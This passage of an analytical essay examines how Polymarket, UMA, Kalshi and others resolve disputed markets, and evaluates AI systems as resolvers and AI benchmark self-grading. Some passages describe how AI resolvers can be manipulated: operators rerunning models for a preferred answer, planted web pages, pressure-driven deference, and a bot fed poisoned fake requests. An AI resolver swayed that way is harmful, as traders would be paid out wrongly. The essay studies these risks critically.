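A recent rise in conflicts could explain only part of the gap. Polymarket had 354 UMA votes in March 2026. If 72% of them involved a voter with a bet, that month alone would account for about 255 of the Journal's 300 or so. The newspapers probably counted different things. For example, they may have used different standards for linking a voter to a Polymarket account, or treated very small bets or groups of related contracts differently. Barron's AI-written searches may also have contained an error.

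Both papers also counted a dispute if it had even one conflicted voter, so the result is sensitive to how many people vote. If 200 people vote and each has a 0.6% chance of holding a bet, there is a 70% chance that at least one does. The share of voting power held by people with bets on each side would be more useful.

Voting power is very concentrated. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. Nicole and Pogkas concluded in Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* that nine wallets had effectively gained control over the most contested bets. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* puts their share at half of the voting power. It also reports that about 230 contracts, with over $1 billion in trading volume, went to a vote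 in April 2026.

If that means half of all staked tokens, the nine could block any answer but would need other voters to reach 65%. Others might readily join them, because voters in the minority are penalized. But neither summary shows that the nine voted together, and nine wallets may not mean nine people, since one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote on behalf of many people.

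### Why matching votes don't prove bias

In Barron's sample, every voter with a bet voted for the outcome they had bet on. The bets may have swayed the votes, but a voter could also have bet and voted the same way because of an honest reading of the rules, as could an author who bets on their own question. Some voters may also have decided how to vote and then bet on the answer they expected to win. That would be unfair to other traders, who didn't know how the votes were going, but it would not make the ruling wrong.

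Honest voters sometimes change their minds after placing a bet. If 5% of them voted against their own position, the chance of 36 matches in a row would be about 16%, which makes a perfect record slightly suspicious. But a voter who changes their mind can sell their shares before voting, and would then not be counted.

Polymarket told Barron's that the penalties discourage people from voting against a verifiable outcome, regardless of their bets. The earlier calculation shows that this is true only if the bet is small or the vote has almost no chance of changing the result. Lambur replied more specifically that "these votes didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all".

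Anyone with the data could check that claim by recounting the votes without anyone who had a bet. Suppose 20 million tokens are staked and 15 million of them back No. If holders with No bets account for 1 million of these, No still has 14 of 19 million, or 74%. If they account for 8 million, No has 7 of 12 million, or 58%, and would fall short. Given how lopsided most votes are, Lambur may well be right about the direct effect. But a recount would miss any influence that bettors had on other voters, as in the Trump–Xi market.

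To test for bias, researchers would need to separate the effect of a voter's bet from the effect of what the voter already believed about the evidence. The most informative bets are those placed before anyone knew the market would be ambiguous. Somebody who bought No shares at the start of March presumably thought that Trump and Xi wouldn't talk, and had no reason yet to have a view on whether Trump's word was sufficient evidence of a call. If early buyers of No later demanded stronger evidence than early buyers of Yes or voters without bets, their positions would probably be the cause. Researchers would need to include early buyers who had sold their shares. For comparison, they could also ask graders who knew nothing about the bets to decide each dispute.

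### The case for voters with something at stake

A trader known as Scout has admitted that he routinely voted on markets he had bet on. He sat on a committee at UMA.rocks, a startup whose customers pool their tokens and let the committee vote for them. UMA.rocks accounts for about 8% of votes in recent disputes. It removed Scout after allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He defended his voting to the Journal, saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest" and that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research.

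He has a point about effort. A voter with $5,000 staked loses $5 by voting wrongly, too little to justify an hour of reading. In March 2026, Polymarket's disputes required more than eleven votes a day, and a token holder who skipped all of them would have lost about 30% of their stake. Voters without a bet therefore have good reason to vote quickly on everything and follow the crowd, or to hand their votes to a committee like Scout's.

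But a bet gives someone a reason to look for the best argument for one answer, even if it is wrong. The students in the mock lawsuit all read the same evidence and still favoured their own side. Knowledgeable traders can post evidence on Discord without voting.

People without bets would put in more effort if they were paid. If three paid reviewers each spent two hours on every dispute in a month with 354 disputes, at $50 an hour, they would cost about $106,000. That expense would be trivial next to the $26.2 billion in trades Polymarket handled in the first quarter of 2026. Reviewers could still bet secretly through an anonymous wallet, but they could lose their jobs if caught.

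### Four disputes

The minerals market is the clearest misresolution of the four. In March 2025, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal before the end of the month. The market had attracted about $7 million. No agreement had been reached when a trader called 50-Pence proposed resolving it to Yes, and the token holders confirmed that resolution. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to a large token holder who cast many Yes votes. Polymarket had already clarified that there was no mutual agreement, and it later conceded that the outcome contradicted this clarification.

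According to a pseudonymous investigator whose work DL News reported, the wallet that proposed Yes had $200,000 on that answer. 50-Pence admitted making the proposal but denied cheating, and pointed out that the US Treasury Secretary had said on television that there would be a deal the next day. This is a weak defence of the ruling, because the Secretary was only predicting a deal. However, the reported bet belonged to the proposer, and neither account shows what the large token holder had bet.

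The market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025 was much more ambiguous. A menswear expert told Wired that Zelensky's outfit met the technical definition of a suit but most people wouldn't think of it as one. Someone proposed resolving the market Yes, others challenged the proposal, and after nine days the market resolved No, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

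In May, UMA had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. A voter who expected others to follow that precedent had reason to choose No, regardless of their own view of the jacket. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, equal to 30% of the number usually voted. Losing traders accused these voters of manipulating the result to protect their own bets, but The Defiant found no proof of this.

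The question in the Strategy market was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The price of Yes rose to 81%, then fell almost to zero when Polymarket posted a clarification (DeFi Rate, *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*). Polymarket told voters that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." About 98.6% of the voting power went to No (The Block).

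The market's title, read on its own, favours Yes because the company sold bitcoin by the deadline. Requiring confirmation by the deadline would be reasonable if traders had known about this requirement when they bet. The market had more than $60 million in trading volume, and one trader stood to receive about $200,000 from a $19,610 bet on Yes (The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026)). Critics accused large token holders of voting to protect their own bets, but did not identify any particular voter's bet in this market.

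The market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran was larger still, with $345 million in volume. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but in June 2026 the two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported on 15 June that token holders would now decide the outcome. On an ordinary reading, an interim agreement is not permanent, so a No would be easier to defend than a Yes. There was no public evidence at that point about what the voters had bet.

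These volumes overstate how much money depended on the rulings, because volume counts every trade, including repeated sales of the same shares. If traders hold 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, and the Yes shares are sold ten times at 50 cents each, that adds $500 to the volume, but the ruling only decides who gets $100. More than 57% of the suit market's $242 million in volume came in the last six days, when people were mostly trading on how the dispute would end.

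For the same reason, critics who want to show that corrupting a vote would be profitable should look at how many shares people still hold when the vote begins, and how many of those belong to voters. Some instead compare the market's volume with the total value of UMA's tokens, which is misleading.

### Polymarket's clarifications and refunds

Polymarket disclaims responsibility in its terms of use for disputes over how its contracts resolve, but in practice it has a great deal of influence over them. Its Markets Team writes the rules and can add a clarification after trading has begun. A clarification can't change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but Polymarket decides what that intent was. The same problem arises when a Manifold creator clarifies their own market, although Polymarket is not known to hold bets on the answer.

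PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA*, part of an independent guide, describes clarifications as the main way Polymarket shapes outcomes and says voters usually treat them as authoritative. We would expect this from the incentives, because every voter sees the clarification and knows the others have too, which makes it the safest guide to how the others will vote. Once Polymarket has stated its view, we can't infer much from a 98.6% majority about what voters would have decided without it.

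Polymarket can use clarifications to protect traders from conflicted voters, as it tried to do in the minerals market, but they also give whoever drafts them valuable inside information. When Yes was at 81% in the Strategy market, No shares cost about 19 cents. Anyone who knew what Polymarket was about to post could have bought them and made roughly 80 cents on each. There is no evidence that anybody did. Polymarket has started to announce the time of its clarifications in advance, so they are less likely to surprise traders, but an insider could still trade on the contents.

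Polymarket has sometimes disagreed with the token holders after a vote. In 2024, the token holders decided that the evidence did not show that Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency. Lambur told DL News that voters had considered No the "least bad answer" to an ambiguous question, but Polymarket publicly rejected the result. Devor also reports that Polymarket has refunded traders in a case where it firmly believed UMA was wrong.

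With this kind of refund, the official answer stands and the winners keep their money, while Polymarket repays the losers. If the losers had bought a million shares at an average of 50 cents, refunding them would cost the company $500,000. Polymarket refused to pay refunds in the minerals market, saying it "wasn't a market failure", even though the result contradicted the company's own clarification. Issuing a clarification before the vote costs Polymarket nothing, so it has a financial reason to step in early.

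According to Polymarket's older documentation, an administrator could settle a market in an emergency after a two-day delay, and the new contracts include a similar backstop. When The Defiant wrote during the Strategy dispute that Polymarket couldn't override the vote, it may have been describing the company's usual practice. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, told the Journal that Polymarket, rather than anonymous token holders, should be responsible for resolving disputes. If the company openly took on that responsibility, traders would know whom to blame for a bad ruling, but Polymarket would find it harder to argue that somebody else makes the decisions.

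## AI systems as resolvers

Token holders without a bet have little reason to study each Polymarket dispute closely. A language model can read the rules and search for evidence in every case, and it holds no shares in the market. UMA's AI resolver costs only about half a cent per question, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

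### From the criteria to an answer

FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research and forecasting tools, has used AI both to write forecasting questions and to resolve them. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

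The model receives the question, its criteria and a prompt containing the operator's instructions. In its prompt, FutureSearch tells the model to read the criteria extremely literally and to look hard for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet. The model then searches the web and opens pages until it has enough evidence to answer.

An operator can limit the model's search to pages published before a cut-off date. In a test on old questions, this stops the model from looking up the official resolution. Publication dates also matter in live use, because a prediction published in June is not evidence of what happened in December.

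The model returns an answer with its reasons. FutureSearch also asks it to list every link and search it used and to name the most likely flaw in its argument. Naming the flaw is similar to the exercise that reduced bias in the mock lawsuit, and it shows a human reviewer where to look first.

Hard cases go to another model or to a person. FutureSearch runs three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on each question, one with a different prompt. If they disagree, it asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

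UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot sorts questions by type before answering them (UMA, 2025). For a sports result or a cryptocurrency price, it writes a short program that gets the figure directly from a data service. For most other questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search engine. A component called the Overseer then checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong. If the evidence isn't available yet, the bot answers "Too Early" and tries again five minutes later.

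The copies of Gemini got the sanctions question wrong. They found no reports that enough new names had been added, so they concluded that this hadn't happened. An absence of news is poor evidence about an obscure list, though it is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland. The reliable way to check was to search the Treasury's database. Bosse and colleagues found that most AI agents have trouble with search forms, pages that load more content after a click, and long PDFs.

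### What the operator still controls

An AI resolver gains nothing from either answer, so using one removes the motive that a Manifold creator with 300 shares in their own question has to resolve it in their favor. But the person who chooses the model, the prompt and the sources may still have a stake in the answer.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, three times each. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 93 markets (36%), while Qwen Max did so in only 10. An operator who could rerun GPT-4o would therefore have had many opportunities to get the answer they preferred.

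An operator who chose the model after seeing the answers would also have a lot of power over the outcomes. The best model agreed with the official result in 232 markets and the worst in 185, so the two must have given different answers in at least 47 markets, or 18% of the total.

The prompt has a smaller effect. In FutureSearch's system, two copies of Gemini with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions, and each disagreed with a third copy that had a different prompt on about 100. If the prompt mentions the answer the operator expects, the model may well give it. Kota cites tests in which leading models deferred to social pressure in 58% of cases.

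In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for locking the model on a blockchain, using the disputed Venezuelan election market as its example. If the model and prompt are both locked when a contract is created, nobody can replace them after learning which answer would pay.

This would be an improvement, but an author could still test several drafts of the criteria on the chosen model and publish the one that suits their bet. Traders could also test which kinds of web page change the model's answer, then publish a page of that kind. Kota points out that if several models share the same search results, one misleading page reaches all of them.

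An AI resolver that checked the edited map of Myrnohrad that night would have been as easy to mislead as a person.

### How FutureSearch estimated its error rate

FutureSearch started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents turned these into 14,073 questions, and other agents rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve them. The company kept only those with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. In January 2026, the resolver answered Yes to 29.1% of them and No to 70.6%, and annulled five.

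To check these answers, the company hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The expert had some help from AI but verified its output carefully, and took 13 minutes per question on average. The system made four errors: it failed to annul two of the three questions that the expert annulled, and it gave one false Yes and one false No.

The raw rates are therefore 3% for annulments and 4% for errors. Bosse and colleagues report slightly higher figures because they assumed beforehand that every possible rate was equally likely. Under that assumption, the estimate after x problems in n questions is

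(x + 1)/(n + 2).

The annulment rate is 4/102 (3.9%) and the error rate is 5/102 (4.9%), which give the headline figures of 96% unambiguous questions and 95% accuracy. With so few problem questions, the true annulment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the true error rate from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The 96% figure reflects the availability of data more than the quality of the wording. The expert annulled all three questions because the required data were unavailable, in one case because of a US government shutdown. Forecasters who rated 149 of the questions for quality judged 8.1% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. People can often resolve a question with unclear wording, so a low annulment rate doesn't mean the wording is good.

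Bosse and colleagues compare their 4% favourably with Metaculus's historical annulment rate of about 8%. But their questions were open for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years and so have more time to go wrong. The plausible range for their rate also includes 8%.

The 95% figure applies to questions that AI agents had selected as easy for AI agents to resolve, so a platform couldn't expect the same accuracy on whatever its users asked. The system also annulled too few questions. If the expert's 3% rate held for the whole set, about 45 questions needed annulment, but the system annulled only five. All five annulments came from Claude, and the copies of Gemini would have annulled none. The prompt may have contributed to the low number, since it asked for a Yes or a No and mentioned annulment only as a possible weakness in the answer.

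FutureSearch has a reputational stake in these results because it built the system it tested. It hired an outside expert to check a random sample, which was a good precaution. A second expert checking the same sample would have shown how often careful people disagree.

### Agreement with UMA

Wen and colleagues compared their models' answers with Polymarket's final results. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed in 89.58% of the 259 markets, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. These three are too close to rank, since only four markets separate the first from the third. GPT-4o agreed in 78.38%, and a version of it designed for web search in 71.43%.

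DeepSeek's rate of agreement with the official results may differ from its accuracy, because some of those results may have been wrong. Suppose 13 of the 259 markets (5%) were misresolved. DeepSeek would have been right in 245 markets (95%) if it disagreed with all 13 of those results, but in only 219 (85%) if it agreed with them all. In the Ukrainian minerals market, a model that correctly answered No would have lost a point for disagreeing with the token holders. Chepkova's report that some voters had bets in the markets they judged is another reason not to assume their votes were correct.

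In a better test, people with no bets on the markets would decide each one from the rules and the evidence, without seeing UMA's answer. They could start with the 27 markets where DeepSeek disagreed with the official result. If DeepSeek were right in many of them, it would be a useful check on the voters. The reviewers would also need to examine some of the markets where DeepSeek and UMA agreed, because both could be wrong.

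Although disputed markets should be harder than ordinary ones, some are easy, so the figure of nearly 90% may be less impressive than it looks. For example, someone may dispute an answer because it was proposed before a match had finished. Wen and colleagues describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's rules, a market with that history never reaches a vote, because token holders decide only after a second dispute. A separate figure for the markets that did go to a vote would be better evidence of whether models can replace the voters.

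Comparing the models with chance also overstates how well they did. If 70% of the disputed markets resolved No, as FutureSearch's questions did, a program that always answered No would agree with the official result 70% of the time, about as often as the weakest model.

The models may also have found the official answer online. Wen and colleagues' prompt told them to use only information from before the ruling, but the search results were not filtered. A search for Zelensky's suit, for example, could easily return articles about how the market resolved, and these might influence a model's answer despite the instruction. Searching only archived pages from before each ruling would solve this problem.

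### Three models on settled Kalshi questions

Kota tested whether several models are better than one, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in or after May 2025. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in one part of the thesis and GPT-4o in another. All three received the same search results, up to ten per question.

Each model alone matched Kalshi's settlement 81–82% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.93%, and giving more weight to confident answers raised it to 83.43%. Combining models therefore improved on the best single model by only about one percentage point.

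In a second version of the system, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before voting. Accuracy fell to 76.11%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The figures in the thesis don't support this explanation very well. The models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of only two individual answers, yet the system got about 80 fewer questions right than a simple majority vote.

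Most of the drop in accuracy must have come before the debate. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without a debate. The two versions used different prompts, which may explain the difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate makes AI resolvers less accurate, and it provides no evidence that debate helps.

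Kota's most useful result helps decide when to ask a person. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, they were right 97.87% of the time. These cases made up 563 questions, or 47% of the total. Accuracy was 75% when the models agreed with less confidence and 58% when they disagreed.

An exchange could settle the 563 questions automatically and send the other 626 to its staff, who would need about 136 hours at FutureSearch's average of 13 minutes each. If the staff made no mistakes, only 12 of the 1,189 answers would be wrong. But Kota found the confidence threshold using the same questions, so it might not work as well on new ones. Even 12 wrong payouts could be expensive in large markets.

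Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 93% for sports and financial questions, 79% for politics, 66% for cryptocurrency and 58% for companies. Some failures came from using the wrong tool. On one question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level, the search returned ten forecasts but no actual prices, and all three models wrongly answered No. A program that looked up the price would have got it right, which is why UMA's bot uses one for cryptocurrency prices.

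| Test | Questions | Standard of comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 of 1,499 questions written and screened by AI | One hired expert | 96 of 100 |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | Polymarket's official result | 89.6% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Kalshi's settlement | 83.4% |

Models are unlikely to be better at disputed markets than at ordinary ones, so the difference between the last two rows probably comes from the tests, which used different models and search methods. Kota's filter also let in pages published up to a day after the resolution date, which could include reports of how Kalshi had settled a market, but it was stricter than an instruction in a prompt. All the models in these tests were at least about a year old by December 2026. Newer ones would probably reason better from the same evidence, but they still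 couldn't use pages that their searches didn't find.

### When the same model forecasts and resolves

FutureSearch used its questions to compare AI forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro, which had also done most of the resolving, came first with a Brier score of 0.134, followed by GPT-5 with 0.149.

A model that resolves questions it also forecast can make its forecasts look more accurate than they were, even without any motive to do so. Suppose a model tends to treat the signing of a treaty as its ratification. As a forecaster, it gives 90% to a question about ratification because a signing ceremony is planned. As a resolver, it answers Yes because the ceremony took place. The treaty was never ratified, so the forecast should have received a Brier score of 0.81, but it receives 0.01.

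Different models share errors too. In Kota's test, Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions but on 77% of those DeepSeek got wrong. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. If the errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time instead of 83%. Kota also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models often agree on the same wrong answer.

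Part of this correlation comes from the evidence rather than the models. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned him, and all three models answered No. People reading the same results would probably have answered No too.

In another case, the question was whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The articles implied cuts of roughly $825 billion. All the models identified this figure but answered No because no article confirmed that the bill had become law. If one of them had also forecast the question with the same caution, resolving it as No would have improved its score.

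Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. FutureSearch asked Claude only when the copies of Gemini disagreed, which happened on 131 questions. Claude overruled the majority in about a quarter of those cases. It had no chance to catch the mistakes that all three copies made, which are the ones a Gemini forecaster is most likely to share. Having Claude check a random sample of the unanimous answers could reveal some of these mistakes and would take little compute.

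A model might also favour its own work directly, by giving its own answer more credit than an equally good one from another model (self-preference). The risk is greater when a model marks written answers, as in many AI benchmarks. FutureSearch's resolver saw only the question and its criteria, so it had no forecast to favour.

Kota's debate gives a rough measure of how firmly models stick to their own answers. The three models initially disagreed on 187 questions. After each had read the others' reasoning, presented anonymously, they still disagreed on 129 (69%). Self-preference could explain this, but the models may also have had good reasons to keep their answers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could show a model the same argument twice, once labeled as its own and once as another model's, and see whether its ruling changes.

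### Whether a 5% error rate changes the ranking

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015. If a resolver flips 4.9% of answers at random, the score of a calibrated 90% forecast rises by about 0.031 under the earlier formula, twice that lead. But random errors affect both forecasters, so they matter much less for the ranking than for the scores.

A resolution error changes the gap between two forecasters' scores only if their forecasts differ. Suppose Gemini gives an event 70% and GPT-5 gives it 50%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores should be 0.49 and 0.25, where lower is better. If the resolver wrongly records a Yes, they score 0.09 and 0.25 instead. Gemini gains 0.40 on GPT-5, twice the difference between their forecasts.

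Over 1,499 questions, a lead of 0.015 adds up to about 22.5 points. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, creating that lead would take about 56 more errors in Gemini's favour than against it. The table shows the same calculation for two closer comparisons in the study, between GPT-5 and its smaller version and between Gemini's forecasts with and without research on related subquestions. For simplicity, missed annulments are counted as false answers.

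| Comparison | Questions | Gap in Brier score | Surplus of one-sided errors needed | Errors expected at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 1,499 | 0.015 | 56 | 73 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 1,499 | 0.006 | 22 | 73 |
| Gemini with and without subquestions | 500 | 0.009 | 11 | 25 |

The 73 errors could account for all of Gemini's lead only if about 65 favoured it and 8 went against it. That split is very unlikely by chance and would require a strong shared bias, so Gemini probably was the better forecaster. The smaller gaps are less certain. For example, a split of 18 to 7 could produce the apparent benefit of subquestions, and that happens by chance about 2% of the time. If the forecasts differ by 40 points instead of 20, half the surplus of favourable errors is enough.

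Bosse and colleagues tested the ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples from the questions, and Gemini came first in every one. Each sample used the same resolutions, so the test accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for errors by the resolver. The expert's check is more relevant to those errors. One of the two false answers was Yes and the other was No, but two errors are far too few to rule out a bias.

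FutureSearch could test for such a bias by having models from several companies resolve all the questions independently. If Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was 0.015 when Gemini resolved the questions but 0.010 when Claude did, the choice of resolver would account for a third of that lead. People would need to check only the questions on which the resolvers disagreed, plus a sample of the rest.

### What the platforms have automated

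Kalshi has gone furthest in using a language model to check its rulings. By June 2026, it had an internal agent, Harrison, that runs on Claude, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. One employee enters the outcome of a market and a second decides it independently. Harrison then compares both answers with its own and flags any mismatch, but people make the decision. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get another review, which can involve the chief regulatory officer.

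This should catch typing errors and careless readings. It would be less useful if employees saw Harrison's answer before giving their own, because they might simply agree with it.

Harrison also reviews draft contracts and suggests changes before trading opens. In PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*, Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara describes this as "battle-testing" the terms. Kalshi needs such tests. It had a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026, and settled it as No because the executive said "Warner Brothers". But a model that overlooks an ambiguity in the draft may overlook it again when checking the outcome. Kalshi also pays users who find flaws during the one or two hours before a new market opens, so the terms are also checked by people who don't share the model's weaknesses.

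Harrison also has a commercial role, recommending which markets Kalshi should list and where to offer trading incentives. Kalshi has also listed contracts on whether a version of Claude would be the top-ranked AI model, so a Claude-based agent may have checked a result about Claude. There is no evidence that either potential conflict affected a ruling, but it would be easy to use another company's model for markets about Claude.

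Massachusetts's attorney general has complained that Kalshi writes the rules and determines the basis for settlement, and that the process "does not serve as an independent intermediary", according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Using an AI agent that Kalshi owns and instructs doesn't address that complaint. Kalshi has been hiring staff to work on automated settlement for sports.

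Most of Polymarket's automation doesn't involve judgement. Polymarket settles its up-or-down markets from a price feed run by Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains. It has also built a contract, described in ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit*, that settles several markets on the same match from one answer. This saves work, but a single wrong score could misresolve every market on the match.

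For other markets, UMA's software opens requests for answers and can replace them after a dispute. OpenZeppelin's audit describes these tasks as separate from the ruling. People or their own programs still propose the answers, and Polymarket can choose who may propose them in each market, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update*.

UMA's AI resolver had a smaller role when UMA described it in July 2025. It posted recommendations on the social network X instead of submitting them to the oracle, and it started work only after a person had proposed an answer. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) sets out the policy that AI proposes and humans decide, under which anyone could challenge the bot's answer and the token holders would have the final say.

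An earlier version of UMA's bot was right only about 60% of the time, and UMA abandoned it. The newer bot was right about 95% of the time when UMA excluded early and ambiguous cases, but about 78% of the time on all markets. The higher figure is useful only if the bot can recognise those cases itself before anyone knows the right answer.

The Overseer also checks answers against the market price, so traders' bets again influence the decision. It rejects an answer if the price implies at least an 85% chance that the opposite is true. This catches errors such as those from a faulty sports feed. But when Yes reached 96.5 cents in the Trump–Xi market, the Overseer would have rejected No, the eventual official answer. After four failed attempts, the bot would have answered "Too Early". A trader who pushed up the price could therefore delay a correct answer, but this alone would not get a false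 one accepted.

Automated proposers have already lost money. One bot answered 86 requests without checking that they belonged to real Polymarket markets, and its owner then paid to dispute the bot's answers. The owner asked UMA's community for compensation in *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests* (USDC.e is a digital token worth about a dollar). The owner accepted responsibility and changed the bot to read each question from Polymarket's own records. A more intelligent model would not have prevented the loss if it had relied on the same stream of fabricated questions.

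The rules of Manifold and Metaculus leave the formal decision to people, but a Manifold creator can ask a chatbot how to resolve their own market. A creator who has bet on the market can ask several chatbots and quote only the answer that favors their bet.

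## AI developers who write and grade their own benchmarks

A company that tests its own AI model can test several versions and announce only the best score, much as a question creator can consult several chatbots and use only the answer they prefer. Customers and investors compare models by these scores, so the company has a financial stake in them. Sometimes the company also wrote the test or paid for it.

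### How a benchmark resembles a forecasting question

One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI acted like a question author when it chose the tasks from the original SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500.

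The scoring rule corresponds to the resolution criteria. A model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, then changes the code. It succeeds only if the new code passes two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the problem is gone and the other that everything else still works. The program that runs the tests is the resolver, and removing a task because its tests are faulty is a form of annulment.

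Unlike most forecasting questions, many benchmark tasks have answers before anybody takes the test. Each SWE-bench task comes with the fix that a programmer originally wrote. An answer set in advance leaves the grader less discretion, but a model may have been trained on it, which is like a forecaster seeing the resolution before forecasting.

Benchmarks also lack traders who lose money when a ruling is wrong. If a developer overstates its model's score, its rivals may lose customers, but they usually can't demand a regrade and often can't see the model's answers. The chance that somebody overturns a false result is therefore small in the earlier incentive model.

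### Who pays for the test and who sees the answers

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 still in preparation.

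Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI conceded that its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

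Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the benchmark's problems. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a developer could benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between two versions of a model. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. The case establishes a conflict of interest but provides no evidence that access to the problems raised o3's score.

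The 50 reserved problems were meant to help settle such doubts. OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. Effective Altruism Forum user bruce pointed out that this set did not yet exist when Epoch AI's staff cited it as a safeguard. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the reserved problems.

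A set of 50 reserved problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has. Luck could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets, so the gap would look suspicious only if the model solved about 12% or less of the reserved problems. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the reserved problems, although it would struggle to explain that as an accident.

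### Publishing the best of many scores

Kalshi has used Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by LMArena, to settle markets on the top AI model. Visitors to the site, rather than developers, grade the answers. They type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. But companies could test unreleased versions of a model there, and the scores of versions they never released stayed private.

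*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March. If a company tests several versions and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average exceed the score of a version chosen in advance. Some of the difference reflects the versions' quality, and the rest is luck, since each score depends on which visitors happened to vote.

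To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. An AI developer gains from publishing the higher of two scores because identical models can differ by this much.

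The two sides disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues report that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and elsewhere that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena objected that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

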